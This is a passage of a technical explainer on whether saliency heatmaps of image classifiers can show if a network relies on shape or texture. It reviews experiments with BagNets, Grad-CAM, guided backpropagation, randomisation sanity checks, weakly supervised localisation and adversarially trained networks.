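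The BagNet with 17-pixel patches ranked the correct label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches did so for 87.6%, although each patch covers only about 2% of the image.

A BagNet's heatmaps are exact, unlike those of an ordinary network. Their average is the class score before conversion to probabilities, and each value depends on a small, known set of pixels. In the maps Brendel and Bethge show for ten randomly chosen test images, most of the evidence lies around the shapes of objects or on predictive details such as the glowing borders of a pumpkin. For animals, eyes and legs are important, while the forest behind a deer has little influence. A reader who didn't know how the network works could easily conclude that it recognises the deer by its form.

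The maps only partly match the grid example, because the evidence gathers at edges and small parts instead of covering the surface evenly. A 33-pixel patch can contain local shape, such as an eye or a hoof. BagNets therefore show that an object-focused map does not require global shape, but they do not show that texture alone produced it.

In another experiment, Brendel and Bethge replaced the evidence from each patch with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. For some thresholds, the accuracy of the 33-pixel network stayed within 3 to 4% of its original value. The altered network only counts the patches that favour the class, so it is closer to the grid's texture model, which counts striped cells.

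Brendel and Bethge also tested whether the image regions that matter to BagNets matter to ordinary networks. They used different heatmaps to choose 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, and masked them. The table shows the average probability that each ordinary network still gave its leading class after masking. A lower number means the heatmap was better at finding regions the network relied on.

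| Network under test | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | BagNet map, 17-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image, was the best of the four conventional methods in this test. The BagNet maps did better, even though only the conventional methods had access to the network under test. This is good evidence that both kinds of network depend on the same parts of the image. It is weaker evidence that they use the same properties of those parts, because masking a part removes its texture, colour and piece of the outline together.

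### How local the evidence is in ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge suggest that many ordinary networks follow at least partly the same strategy as BagNets. Their strongest evidence is from VGG-16, whose accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on texturised images. Masking widely separated parts of a picture also had nearly independent effects on this network. Deeper networks combined distant parts more, and the texturising procedure does not work for ResNet or DenseNet.

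Shuffling experiments give mixed results. In the control experiment by Burgert and colleagues, shuffling lowered accuracy by more than its artificial lines alone did, which suggests that the arrangement of the patches matters to ordinary networks. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports that shuffled images are almost trivial for some architectures and very hard for others. VGG networks are among those that do badly, even though VGG-16 performs well on texturised images, possibly because shuffling creates hard edges between tiles and texture synthesis does not. Shuffling would slightly change even a BagNet's score, because its patches overlap and some would straddle the new seams.

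In an ordinary CNN, a cell of the last layer can also depend on much more of the image than the patch beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the step from the cell to the pixels below it a "huge leap of trust", but adds that CNNs do preserve localised information. Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this step in *FAME* by changing an image until the activation in one cell approached zero and recording which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background around it.

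Other work suggests that most of the influence is still fairly local. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) notes that the region that could influence a unit often covers the entire image, but the actual influence is concentrated in a much smaller area. *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) measured this for a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Compared with a version with a smaller field of view, many more pixels had a slight influence on each cell, but the number with a strong influence was only a little larger.

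The map is harder to interpret when each cell draws on a large part of the image. A cell on the zebra's flank could then contain information about the whole outline, so a shape-reliant network could also have its evidence there. A real network could therefore resemble the shape model on the grid, with a map that fills the body as the texture model's does.

### A network trained on the shape of sculptures

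A network's task may not determine which property it uses. In *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes*, Fouhey, Gupta and Zisserman (2016) trained a CNN to predict 12 attributes of a sculpture's three-dimensional shape from a photograph, such as whether the sculpture had flat surfaces, holes, thin structures or a rough surface. Their collection contained 143,000 photographs of 2,197 works by 242 artists. They tested the network on works by artists who did not appear in the training set.

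To draw CAMs, Fouhey and colleagues replaced the network's last layers with average pooling and retrained it. They then compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the sculptures in 40 photographs. They measured the probability that a random pixel on the sculpture has a higher map value than a random background pixel, so chance is 50%. The map for every attribute reached at least 71%, and the average of all the maps reached 85%. They concluded that the sculpture itself was driving the predictions, whichever part of it the network used.

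That conclusion is about location, and a sculpture's material, colour and surface pattern are in the same place as its shape. They can also help to predict the attributes. Most marble statues have no flat surfaces, for example, so a network could answer "not flat" after recognising marble. Fouhey and colleagues thought that rough surfaces explained the maps for roughness, but one map, of a set of stools, suggested to them that the network might be responding to particular texture frequencies.

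The experiment used computer-generated objects that changed gradually from a sphere into a cube, and recorded the network's estimate of how flat each one was. Some objects combined the outline of one shape with the shading of the other. The table gives the difference between the lowest and highest flatness scores in each test.

| What changed from sphere to cube | What stayed fixed | Range of flatness scores |
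|---|---|---|
| Shading and outline | nothing | 0.85 |
| Shading | outline of a sphere | 0.71 |
| Shading | outline of a cube | 0.73 |
| Outline | shading of a sphere | 0.15 |
| Outline | shading of a cube | 0.14 |

The network did use shape, but it took most of its information from shading and relatively little from the outline. A reader could easily have concluded that it relied mainly on the outline, because the saliency map followed the sculpture's contour.

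In a further test, the researchers gave the objects six surfaces, including marble, wood and leopard print. The network still ranked the shapes almost correctly on every surface, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true geometry. But the surface also affected its outputs, and marble changed its estimates of how flat the objects were. These tests used the original network, not the one retrained for the maps. The two networks gave similar outputs on the test photographs, with an average correlation of 0.87.

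### Hard cases

The argument that surface evidence fills the outline fails when the surface pattern and the object cover different areas. The simplest case is a texture that continues into the background. If four background cells on the grid are striped too, the texture model's map covers ten cells, while the shape model's still covers six. In real photographs, this effect might appear where one zebra stands in front of another.

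*Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) shows something similar in a system that marks camouflaged animals in photographs. The region it marks for a ghost pipefish extends into the rock beside it, which has the same texture. This region is a detector's output, not a heatmap, but it suggests what a surface-based map would look like there. It does not prove that a model doesn't use shape. The grid's shape model is given the occupied cells, but a real network has to find the animal's edge first, which camouflage makes difficult for any model. A clean boundary in an ordinary photograph is not evidence that a model uses shape either, because most backgrounds differ from the object in texture or colour.

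Sometimes the surface a model relies on is outside the object. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish for the camera. A heatmap can reveal this because the fingers and the fish are in different parts of the image.

A uniformly coloured object, such as a lemon, has hardly any texture. A model that relies on colour still finds evidence in every cell of the lemon, so its map fills the outline. A model that relies on edges and processes small patches would find evidence just around the rim, because a patch from the middle contains only yellow. Whether the map shows a filled disc or a ring could therefore indicate whether the model relies on colour or shape. However, a coarse grid can blur a ring into a disc, and a cell in the middle of the lemon may also receive input from the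 rim.

The baseline can also distort the map of a plain surface. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel zero attribution, so a panther's black coat would get none even if the model recognised the animal by it. Input times gradient has the same problem with a different colour, because the standard preprocessing for ImageNet photographs, which BagNets also use, subtracts an average colour close to mid-grey. A surface of exactly that colour becomes zero, so its attribution is zero however much the model relies on it. Occlusion with a grey square may likewise change little on a grey elephant.

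A distinctive pattern may also cover only a small part of the object. BagNets detected flamingos by their beaks and confused them with other birds, such as storks. A map of such evidence marks the beak and leaves the body dark. *Region-CAM* (2025) notes that common CAM methods often emphasise only the most discriminative region. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) interprets the narrower Grad-CAM maps of ordinary ImageNet models as a sign that they attend to texture. But a model that relied on the shape of the beak would highlight the same spot, so a narrow map does not show that a model relies on texture either.

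## How heatmap methods add an object-like look of their own

Real attribution methods add patterns of their own to a heatmap, whereas the grid example treated the heatmap as an accurate record of where a model's evidence lies. Some methods enlarge a coarse grid and others copy edges from the photograph, so a heatmap can look like the object whichever cue the network uses.

### Enlarging a coarse grid

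A ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 photograph to a 7 × 7 grid, as Cao and Wu (2021) note in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. On a 14 × 14 grid, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Grad-CAM gives each cell one number, so it can't locate evidence more precisely than one cell.

Software commonly draws the overlay with bilinear interpolation, which puts each cell's value at the cell's centre and blends gradually between centres. One high cell surrounded by zeros becomes a smooth patch of 64 × 64 pixels, four times the area of the cell. Suppose a network relies on a zebra's eye and the tip of its ear, each 10 pixels square and in neighbouring cells. This evidence covers 200 pixels, but the enlarged map is above zero over 96 × 64 = 6,144 pixels, so a reader sees a single patch over the head.

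The software usually also rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A map with values from 0.001 to 0.002 can therefore have the same colours as one with values from 1 to 2, so a bright blob does not mean strong evidence. A zebra's leg may be narrower than one cell of the heatmap, so if the overlay seems to follow the legs, that detail comes from the photograph underneath.

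### Activity in untrained networks

Cells on the object can be more active than the background even in an untrained network. Cao and Wu added up all the feature maps in the last layer of a ResNet-50 with random weights, kept the cells above the average and drew a box around them. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two cover together. The untrained network's boxes were correct for 48.2% of ImageNet photographs, against 51.9% for the trained network's. On a collection of bird photographs, the figures were 41.8% and 44.8%.

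They conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off in smooth regions. Accuracy fell when they removed layers or replaced the ReLUs with sigmoid or arctan functions, which supports this. But it did not fall with ELU or softplus, which don't set negative inputs to exactly zero, so switched-off units can't be the whole explanation.

CAM depends more on training because it also uses the final layer's weights. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 52.9% with trained weights and 33.8% with random ones. An object-shaped CAM is therefore better evidence of learning than an object-shaped sum of activations, although neither shows which cue the model used.

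### Multiplying by the input

Input times gradient can copy the photograph into the map. Suppose black pixels have the value 0, white pixels have the value 1, and the gradients are random noise. The product is noise on a zebra's white stripes and zero on its black ones, so the stripes are visible in a map that contains no information about the model. Integrated gradients also multiplies by a factor that depends on the image, the difference between the image and the baseline.

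*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) multiplied the picture by random numbers instead of the gradient. The picture's structure dominated the product, especially when most pixels were zero, as in handwritten digits on a black background.

Even the plain gradient can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter *w* over a greyscale picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel *p* is a sum over $B(p)$, the 3 × 3 block of positions centred on that pixel:

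$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in B(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

Here *ℓ* is the output, $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU is active at position *q* and 0 otherwise, and $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight for the offset between the two positions. The gradient is constant in a uniform area, where all nine neighbouring positions are in the same state, but changes at an edge, where some are active and others are not. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deeper networks.

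### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by setting negative values to zero as the calculation passes backward through each ReLU. This produces much crisper pictures than the plain gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues used this method to make the finer map that they multiplied with Grad-CAM to bring out a tiger cat's stripes and ears.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the crispness as partial recovery of the input image. Their simplest case is a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Let *y* be a patch of the image, $w_i$ one of *N* random filters and $v_i$ the random weight that connects this filter's response to the class score. For each patch, guided backpropagation computes, up to scaling,

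$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot y > 0\,] \;\approx\; c\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The factor in square brackets is 1 for filters that respond to the patch and 0 for the rest, and *c* is a positive constant. A random filter that responds to a patch resembles it slightly, and averaging over many such filters cancels everything except the pattern of the patch. Together, these patterns approximately reproduce the image. The class has no influence, because the average of the positive weights is about the same for every class. The plain gradient also keeps the negative weights, which cancel the positive ones and leave only noise.

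Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat and 256 random filters. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. They then altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

Training does affect the guided map, because the trained convolutional layers filter out patches that lack the patterns they detect. This removes much of the background, so the object stands out more. However, the filtering is almost the same for every class. A sharp outline in a guided map therefore doesn't show that the network uses shape, since the method would produce one anyway.

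### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them (over 95% training accuracy), and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

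In the first test, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM did not. Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave a mixed result. With Inception v3, an ImageNet network, their maps still showed the form of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero almost immediately for signed values. The information about the model was in the signs, which a display of absolute values removes.

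In the second test, integrated gradients maps still showed the digit clearly when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst might accept such a map as genuine. They also found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome of these checks depends on the choice of task. When a picture contains only a digit, the maps for a random network and for a trained network that uses the digit may both highlight it. The maps then agree because both are reasonable, so their similarity is not evidence against the method.

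To separate the explanations, they designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from an untrained one. In one task, a network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing. Another put a digit and a geometric shape in the same picture, and one network learned to identify the digit and another the shape. A third used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation produced different maps for trained and random networks, and in the tasks with two objects it highlighted the relevant one.

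The reply shows that guided backpropagation can contain information about the model, which fits the finding that trained layers filter out some patches. But it doesn't show that the outline is evidence of shape use. The tasks with two objects only required the map to select the right object, so a method that copies the selected object's edges would succeed.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing the randomisation tests may be too weak a requirement to tell methods apart. Researchers still use the tests as a first check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), whose maps changed considerably after randomisation. Grad-CAM also passes, yet it can highlight parts of an image that have no effect on the output.

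### Areas the network cannot access

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that has no access to the bottom of the image. They removed the final pooling step from VGG-16, so the last convolutional layer passes a 14 × 14 grid to the fully connected layers. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all weights from the bottom nine rows of the grid at zero and trained the network on ImageNet.

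The cells just above the blocked rows still receive input from pixels further down, so the inaccessible strip is smaller than nine rows. It is 54 pixels high and covers 24% of the image. With the block, the network ranked the correct label in its top five for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block.

The researchers then made pictures with two objects of the same class, one in the visible area and one in the strip. One set combined ImageNet photographs, and the other used a generative model. For each heatmap $\Lambda$ they computed

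$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

which is 0 if the strip is empty. A completely uniform map would score √(54/224), or about 0.49.

| Method | Combined photographs, 100 × μ | Generated pictures, 100 × μ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
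| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The effect is smaller than the percentages may suggest, because μ uses squared values. A μ of 0.227 means the strip holds about 5% of the sum of squares. But the correct value is zero, and a reader who saw the second object highlighted would wrongly conclude that it contributed to the label.

Grad-CAM makes this error because it averages each feature map's gradient over the whole grid to get a single weight. If fur in the visible area raises the score, the feature map that responds to fur gets a positive weight everywhere, including in the blocked strip. HiResCAM avoids this by weighting each cell by its own gradient, which is zero for the blocked cells.

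Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyzed a simple network with random weights that is blocked from using the lower half of the image. They proved that with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell is at least a positive constant times the norm of the image patch there. Grad-CAM therefore tends to be positive wherever the image isn't black.

The problem does not arise in networks that end with global average pooling and one linear layer, such as a standard ResNet-50, because each feature map's gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging it loses no information.

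### Attribution to conspicuous features

Some methods also favour whatever is bright or high in contrast. *Feature salience*, published in February 2026, tested this with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In one version of the training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent white watermark, which made the watermark informative. In another, 50% of each had it, so it was uninformative. A third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained CNNs with three convolutional layers on each version, using five random starts for each of five data splits.

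The test of what the networks had learned was their AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. The networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes, so they relied on the watermark. Those trained on the 50% version scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

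The researchers then divided the average attribution per watermark pixel by the average per pixel for the whole picture. A value of 1 means the two averages were equal. The table gives the results for two of the five methods on cat pictures. LRP-αβ is a version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

| Watermark in training | Integrated gradients, watermark present | Integrated gradients, absent | LRP-αβ, watermark present | LRP-αβ, absent |
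|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.89 | 1.11 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| 50% of each | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| None | 2.44 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

A simple edge filter, which uses no network, gave a ratio of 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. Across the five methods, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

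The researchers then reversed the pixel values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks classified about as well as before, but with Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area. Integrated gradients showed the same drop for networks trained on images with watermarks, and no clear shift for the others. All three methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, so white pixels lose attribution when their value is close to zero. LRP-αβ and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, still gave the watermark more attribution.

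The last experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the informative version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the uninformative version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the informative version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the uninformative pictures. But four of the five methods assigned more importance to lightness in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the changes only when lightness had been informative.

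The comparison between the 80/20 and 50/50 networks is the strongest evidence, because the networks clearly differed in their use of the watermark but their maps hardly differed. The high values for networks that had never seen a watermark are less conclusive. Those networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their output. The study also discusses the possibility that the 50/50 networks used the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath. It used small CNNs and didn't test Grad-CAM or the plain gradient.

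A zebra's coat is bright and high in contrast, like the watermark, so methods with this tendency would highlight the coat whether the network used the stripes, the outline or neither.

### Maps that miss the object

Some artefacts do not make a heatmap look object-focused. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, May 2026) examined classifiers for wafer maps, which are small pictures of the working and defective chips on a silicon wafer. The nine classes included a ring of defects at the edge and a cluster in the centre. Two CNNs, a ResNet-18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet-121, had the same balanced accuracy, 0.901.

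The ResNet's and DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps looked quite different. The ResNet's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, while the DenseNet's usually had one at the lower right or lower left. Neither network's maps followed the defects. The average rank correlation between map and defect pixels was 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet. The maps appeared to vary with the class on the usual overlay mainly because the wafer was visible through the colours.

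Jia and colleagues tested whether the networks depended on the highlighted areas anyway by setting pixels to zero in the order given by each map. They recorded the average probability of the predicted class as they did so, so a lower average means a better map. RISE, the last method in the table, covers random parts of the picture 4,000 times and records how the output changes.

| Order of removal | ResNet-18 with attention | DenseNet-121 |
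|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.508 |
| RISE | 0.091 | 0.130 |

Grad-CAM was no better than a random order, although the RISE results show that both networks depended strongly on particular pixels. RISE may have had an advantage because it also sets pixels to zero. Jia and colleagues checked for programming errors, found none, and attribute the fixed blobs to the networks' learned filters and gradient paths.

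The small size of the images, 64 × 64 pixels, may also have contributed. Another network in the study, Swin-Tiny, reduces them to a grid of 2 × 2 cells. If the CNNs' final grids were similarly coarse, Grad-CAM could do little more than highlight one corner of the image.

The same methods performed differently on colour photographs of manufactured objects and materials, with networks already trained on ImageNet. Removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave scores of 0.413 for the ResNet and 0.671 for the DenseNet, better than RISE's 0.886 and 0.938 (lower is better). The Grad-CAM maps still overlapped little with the actual defects, scoring 0.13 and 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match.

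## Differences between models that a heatmap can show

A heatmap can distinguish two models when their evidence lies in different places. The two models on the grid had the same map only because the animal's stripes and body occupied the same cells. Many practical questions are easier because they concern cues in different places, such as whether a classifier uses the animal or the grass, a bird's head or its wings, or an object's edge or its interior. Altered images can also answer these questions, but someone has to think of the right alteration first. A heatmap can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, such as the anglers' fingers that BagNets used to identify a tench.

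### The trunk or its surroundings

Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *BarkNet-Lite*, trained a small CNN to identify trees by their bark. Their collection has 14,258 smartphone photographs of 20 species from four districts of Bangladesh. They left the photographs uncropped, so foliage, fallen leaves or sky can appear alongside the trunk. Some species came from only part of the area. The coast she-oak, for example, grew only near the sea, so a network could have learned to recognise it by the sand.

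Test accuracy would not have exposed such a shortcut, because the researchers took 10 to 40 photographs of each tree and then split the collection by photograph. Pictures of the same trunk and its surroundings are therefore in both the training and test sets, so a background that helped in training would also help in testing. A heatmap would show the shortcut as high values on the sand.

The network has one pathway for texture at several scales and another for colour, which branches off early and rejoins the first at two later points. Its average accuracy over five training runs was 96.6%. The heatmaps come from another run, with an accuracy of 95.9%. Ali and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for one correctly classified photograph of each species. The maps highlight the trunk for every species except the royal palm, whose map is almost uniform.

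They then used 200 test photographs to check whether the network depended on the highlighted areas. They measured this with the deletion score from the wafer study and with the insertion score, which is the average probability the network gives the class as pixels are restored, in the map's order, to a picture that starts with all of them removed.

| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
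|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 |

Grad-CAM did better than a random order on both measures. Its advantage in deletion was only 0.044, with a reported spread of 0.154. If that spread is the standard deviation across photographs, the average difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the map may be no better than random for many individual photographs. Ali and colleagues suggest that the difference is modest because a texture classifier uses evidence from all over the trunk, so removing one area leaves plenty behind. That is plausible, but a classifier that relied on the colour of the bark would produce the same result.

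The maps also became almost uniform when the researchers randomised the weights of the last layers, so the maps depend on what the network had learned. Together, these results make it unlikely that the network relied mainly on the scenery, though they don't rule out a smaller contribution from it. The researchers photographed the trees from 20 to 60 centimetres away, so the trunk probably fills much of the frame, and even a poor map would often highlight it. Pasting the trunks onto other backgrounds would test the scenery's influence more directly.

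The maps do not show whether the network uses texture or colour. When Ali and colleagues removed the first texture stage and retrained the network, accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points. This also removed the colour pathway, which starts at that stage, so they attribute the result to neither texture nor colour. Removing only the colour pathway would not settle the question, because the texture pathway also receives full-colour photographs. The researchers varied brightness and contrast during training but not hue, so training did little to discourage the network from using colour. Testing it on greyscale photographs would be a simple first step.

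Ali and colleagues conclude that the predictions rest on fissures, pores and leaf scars in the bark. The location of the heat only weakly supports this because, as they acknowledge, the 7 × 7 grid cannot resolve individual fissures. A cell that contains a fissure also contains the colour of the bark beside it.

The network may also recognise individual trees rather than species. If it had learned to identify one particular trunk by a scar or a patch of lichen, the map would still highlight the trunk. Ali and colleagues consider their data split the largest threat to their results. Their records show which tree each photograph came from, so a future test could use only trees not used in training.

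The network misclassified a quarter of the lychee photographs, most often as the mast tree, which can have similar smooth, dark grey-brown bark. In the misclassified pictures that Ali and colleagues examined, the maps for the correct and incorrect species highlighted the same patch of bark. A reviewer can infer from these maps that the background did not mislead the network, but not which property of the bark did.

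### Maps that cover only a part

Class activation maps (CAMs) often cover much less than the whole object. This is a familiar problem in weakly supervised object localisation, where researchers try to locate objects with a network trained only on image labels. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) shows CAMs that highlight only a bird's head, a lamp's shade or the two ends of a pillar.

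Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, explain why. They treat a CAM as an estimate of how strongly each patch predicts the label:

$$s(M) = p(Y = 1 \mid M)$$

Here *M* is what the patch shows, such as a duck's head, and *Y* is 1 if the picture has the label "duck". The score depends on how well the patch predicts the label, whether or not the patch is part of the duck. Suppose that duck pictures supply 90% of the patches showing a duck's head, 60% of those showing water and 50% of those showing webbed feet. A threshold of 0.7 then selects only the head, 0.55 adds the water, and 0.4 adds the feet, so no threshold selects the whole duck without the water. Choe and colleagues prove that a correct threshold exists only if every part of the object predicts the label at least as well as every part of the background.

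Saliency maps of texture-reliant models highlight the whole object only when its texture is distinctive all over, as a zebra's is.

How much of the object is distinctive also depends on the other classes. Plain brown feathers distinguish a bird from a car but not from many other birds. Choe and colleagues suspect that this is why localisation methods struggle on a collection that contains only birds, where networks need to attend only to parts of the bird. They expect adding pictures without birds to help. Two networks that both use texture but were trained on different classes could therefore produce a broad map and a narrow map of the same photograph.

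If one network's map highlights the bird's head and another's highlights its wing, the networks probably use different evidence. The comparison is less reliable when one map is just broader than the other. Choe and colleagues show a photograph of a duck for which the ordinary CAM peaks on the face, while maps from two later methods spread over the body. Both methods hide parts of the picture or the network's features during training, so the network has to learn from other areas. Yet when the researchers chose the best threshold for each map, the resulting boxes were about equally accurate. A single fixed threshold can exclude the body in one map and include it in another, even though both maps rank it above the background.

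The architecture also affects the width of the map. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) reports that maps from VGG networks often show only the most distinctive region, while maps from other networks sometimes cover the entire picture. In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae et al. (2020) widened narrow maps by changing the pooling, the treatment of negative weights and the threshold. *CAM Back Again* (2024) still describes CAMs as favouring small distinctive parts.

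Choe and colleagues tested CAM and five later methods with three network architectures and three datasets. CAM's average localisation score was 63.8%, and the later methods scored between 1.1 percentage points lower and 0.2 points higher. A round blob in the middle of every picture, made without a network, scored 52.3%. Much of the methods' scores could therefore come from photographers putting objects in the centre.

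Developers may also have chosen a localisation map because it fits the object. According to *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024), researchers in weakly supervised localisation use hand-drawn boxes around objects to select both the network and the threshold. If a map from such a system covers the object neatly, that is weak evidence that the classifier would do so without this selection.

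### Contours and interiors

A network that uses an object's contour and one that uses its surface could have different maps if the maps are fine enough to separate the two. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training replaces each training picture with a slightly altered version that makes the network's error as large as possible:

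$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The alteration *δ* has to stay within a small set *S*. In one setting, for example, no pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training then adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce the error *ℓ* on these altered pictures.

Zhang and Zhu used SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over 100 noisy copies of a picture. Its maps have one value per pixel, so they avoid the blur of a 7 × 7 grid. The maps for the adversarially trained networks were sparse and mainly followed the objects' contours, while those for the standard networks were noisy and followed the contours less. The difference persisted when the researchers repainted the pictures in another style or pushed their pixel values to extremes.

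Both networks had the same architecture and the researchers used the same method on both, so the tendency of gradient maps to trace edges, which can occur even when a network has random weights, can't easily explain this result. It is harder to rule out that adversarial training removed noise from the map without making the network rely more on shape. A gradient measures how sensitive a network is to tiny pixel changes, and adversarial training reduces that sensitivity.

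Zhang and Zhu tested their interpretation with altered pictures. They replaced the texture using style transfer, and removed much of it using saturation, which pushes each pixel value towards 0 or 1. At the strongest setting, a value of 0.75 becomes 0.999. They also shuffled patches to disrupt shape. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, they included a deliberately undertrained standard network as a control.

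The table gives their results on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. Every row except the first gives the accuracy on pictures that the network had classified correctly before the change. The adversarially trained network is the one with the limit of 8.

| Pictures | Standard | Undertrained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Repainted in another style | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
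| Strongly saturated | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 patches | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 patches | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |
| Shuffled, 8 × 8 patches | 10.8% | 6.0% | 7.7% |

The adversarially trained network handled the loss of texture better and the loss of global shape worse, which supports the interpretation of the maps. With stronger training, as the perturbation limit rose from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, accuracy on saturated pictures rose from 34.8% to 51.9%, and accuracy on pictures shuffled in a 4 × 4 grid fell from 35.0% to 20.1%.

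The control weakens part of this evidence. On 4 × 4 shuffling, the adversarially trained network scored 31 percentage points below the standard one, but the undertrained network also scored 18 points below it, so generally weaker performance could explain more than half of the gap. Saturation gives clearer evidence, because the undertrained network did barely better than the standard one. On repainted pictures, the adversarially trained network's advantage was small for Caltech-256 but larger for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, where it scored 18.8% and the standard network scored 7.3%.

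Zhang and Zhu also filtered the pictures by spatial frequency. With only the coarse structure left, which they associate with shape, an adversarially trained network scored 71.1% and the standard one 15.8%. With only the fine detail left, which they associate with texture, the scores were 3.6% and 16.5%. But a blurred picture also keeps large areas of colour, so this test alone doesn't show that the adversarially trained network uses contours.

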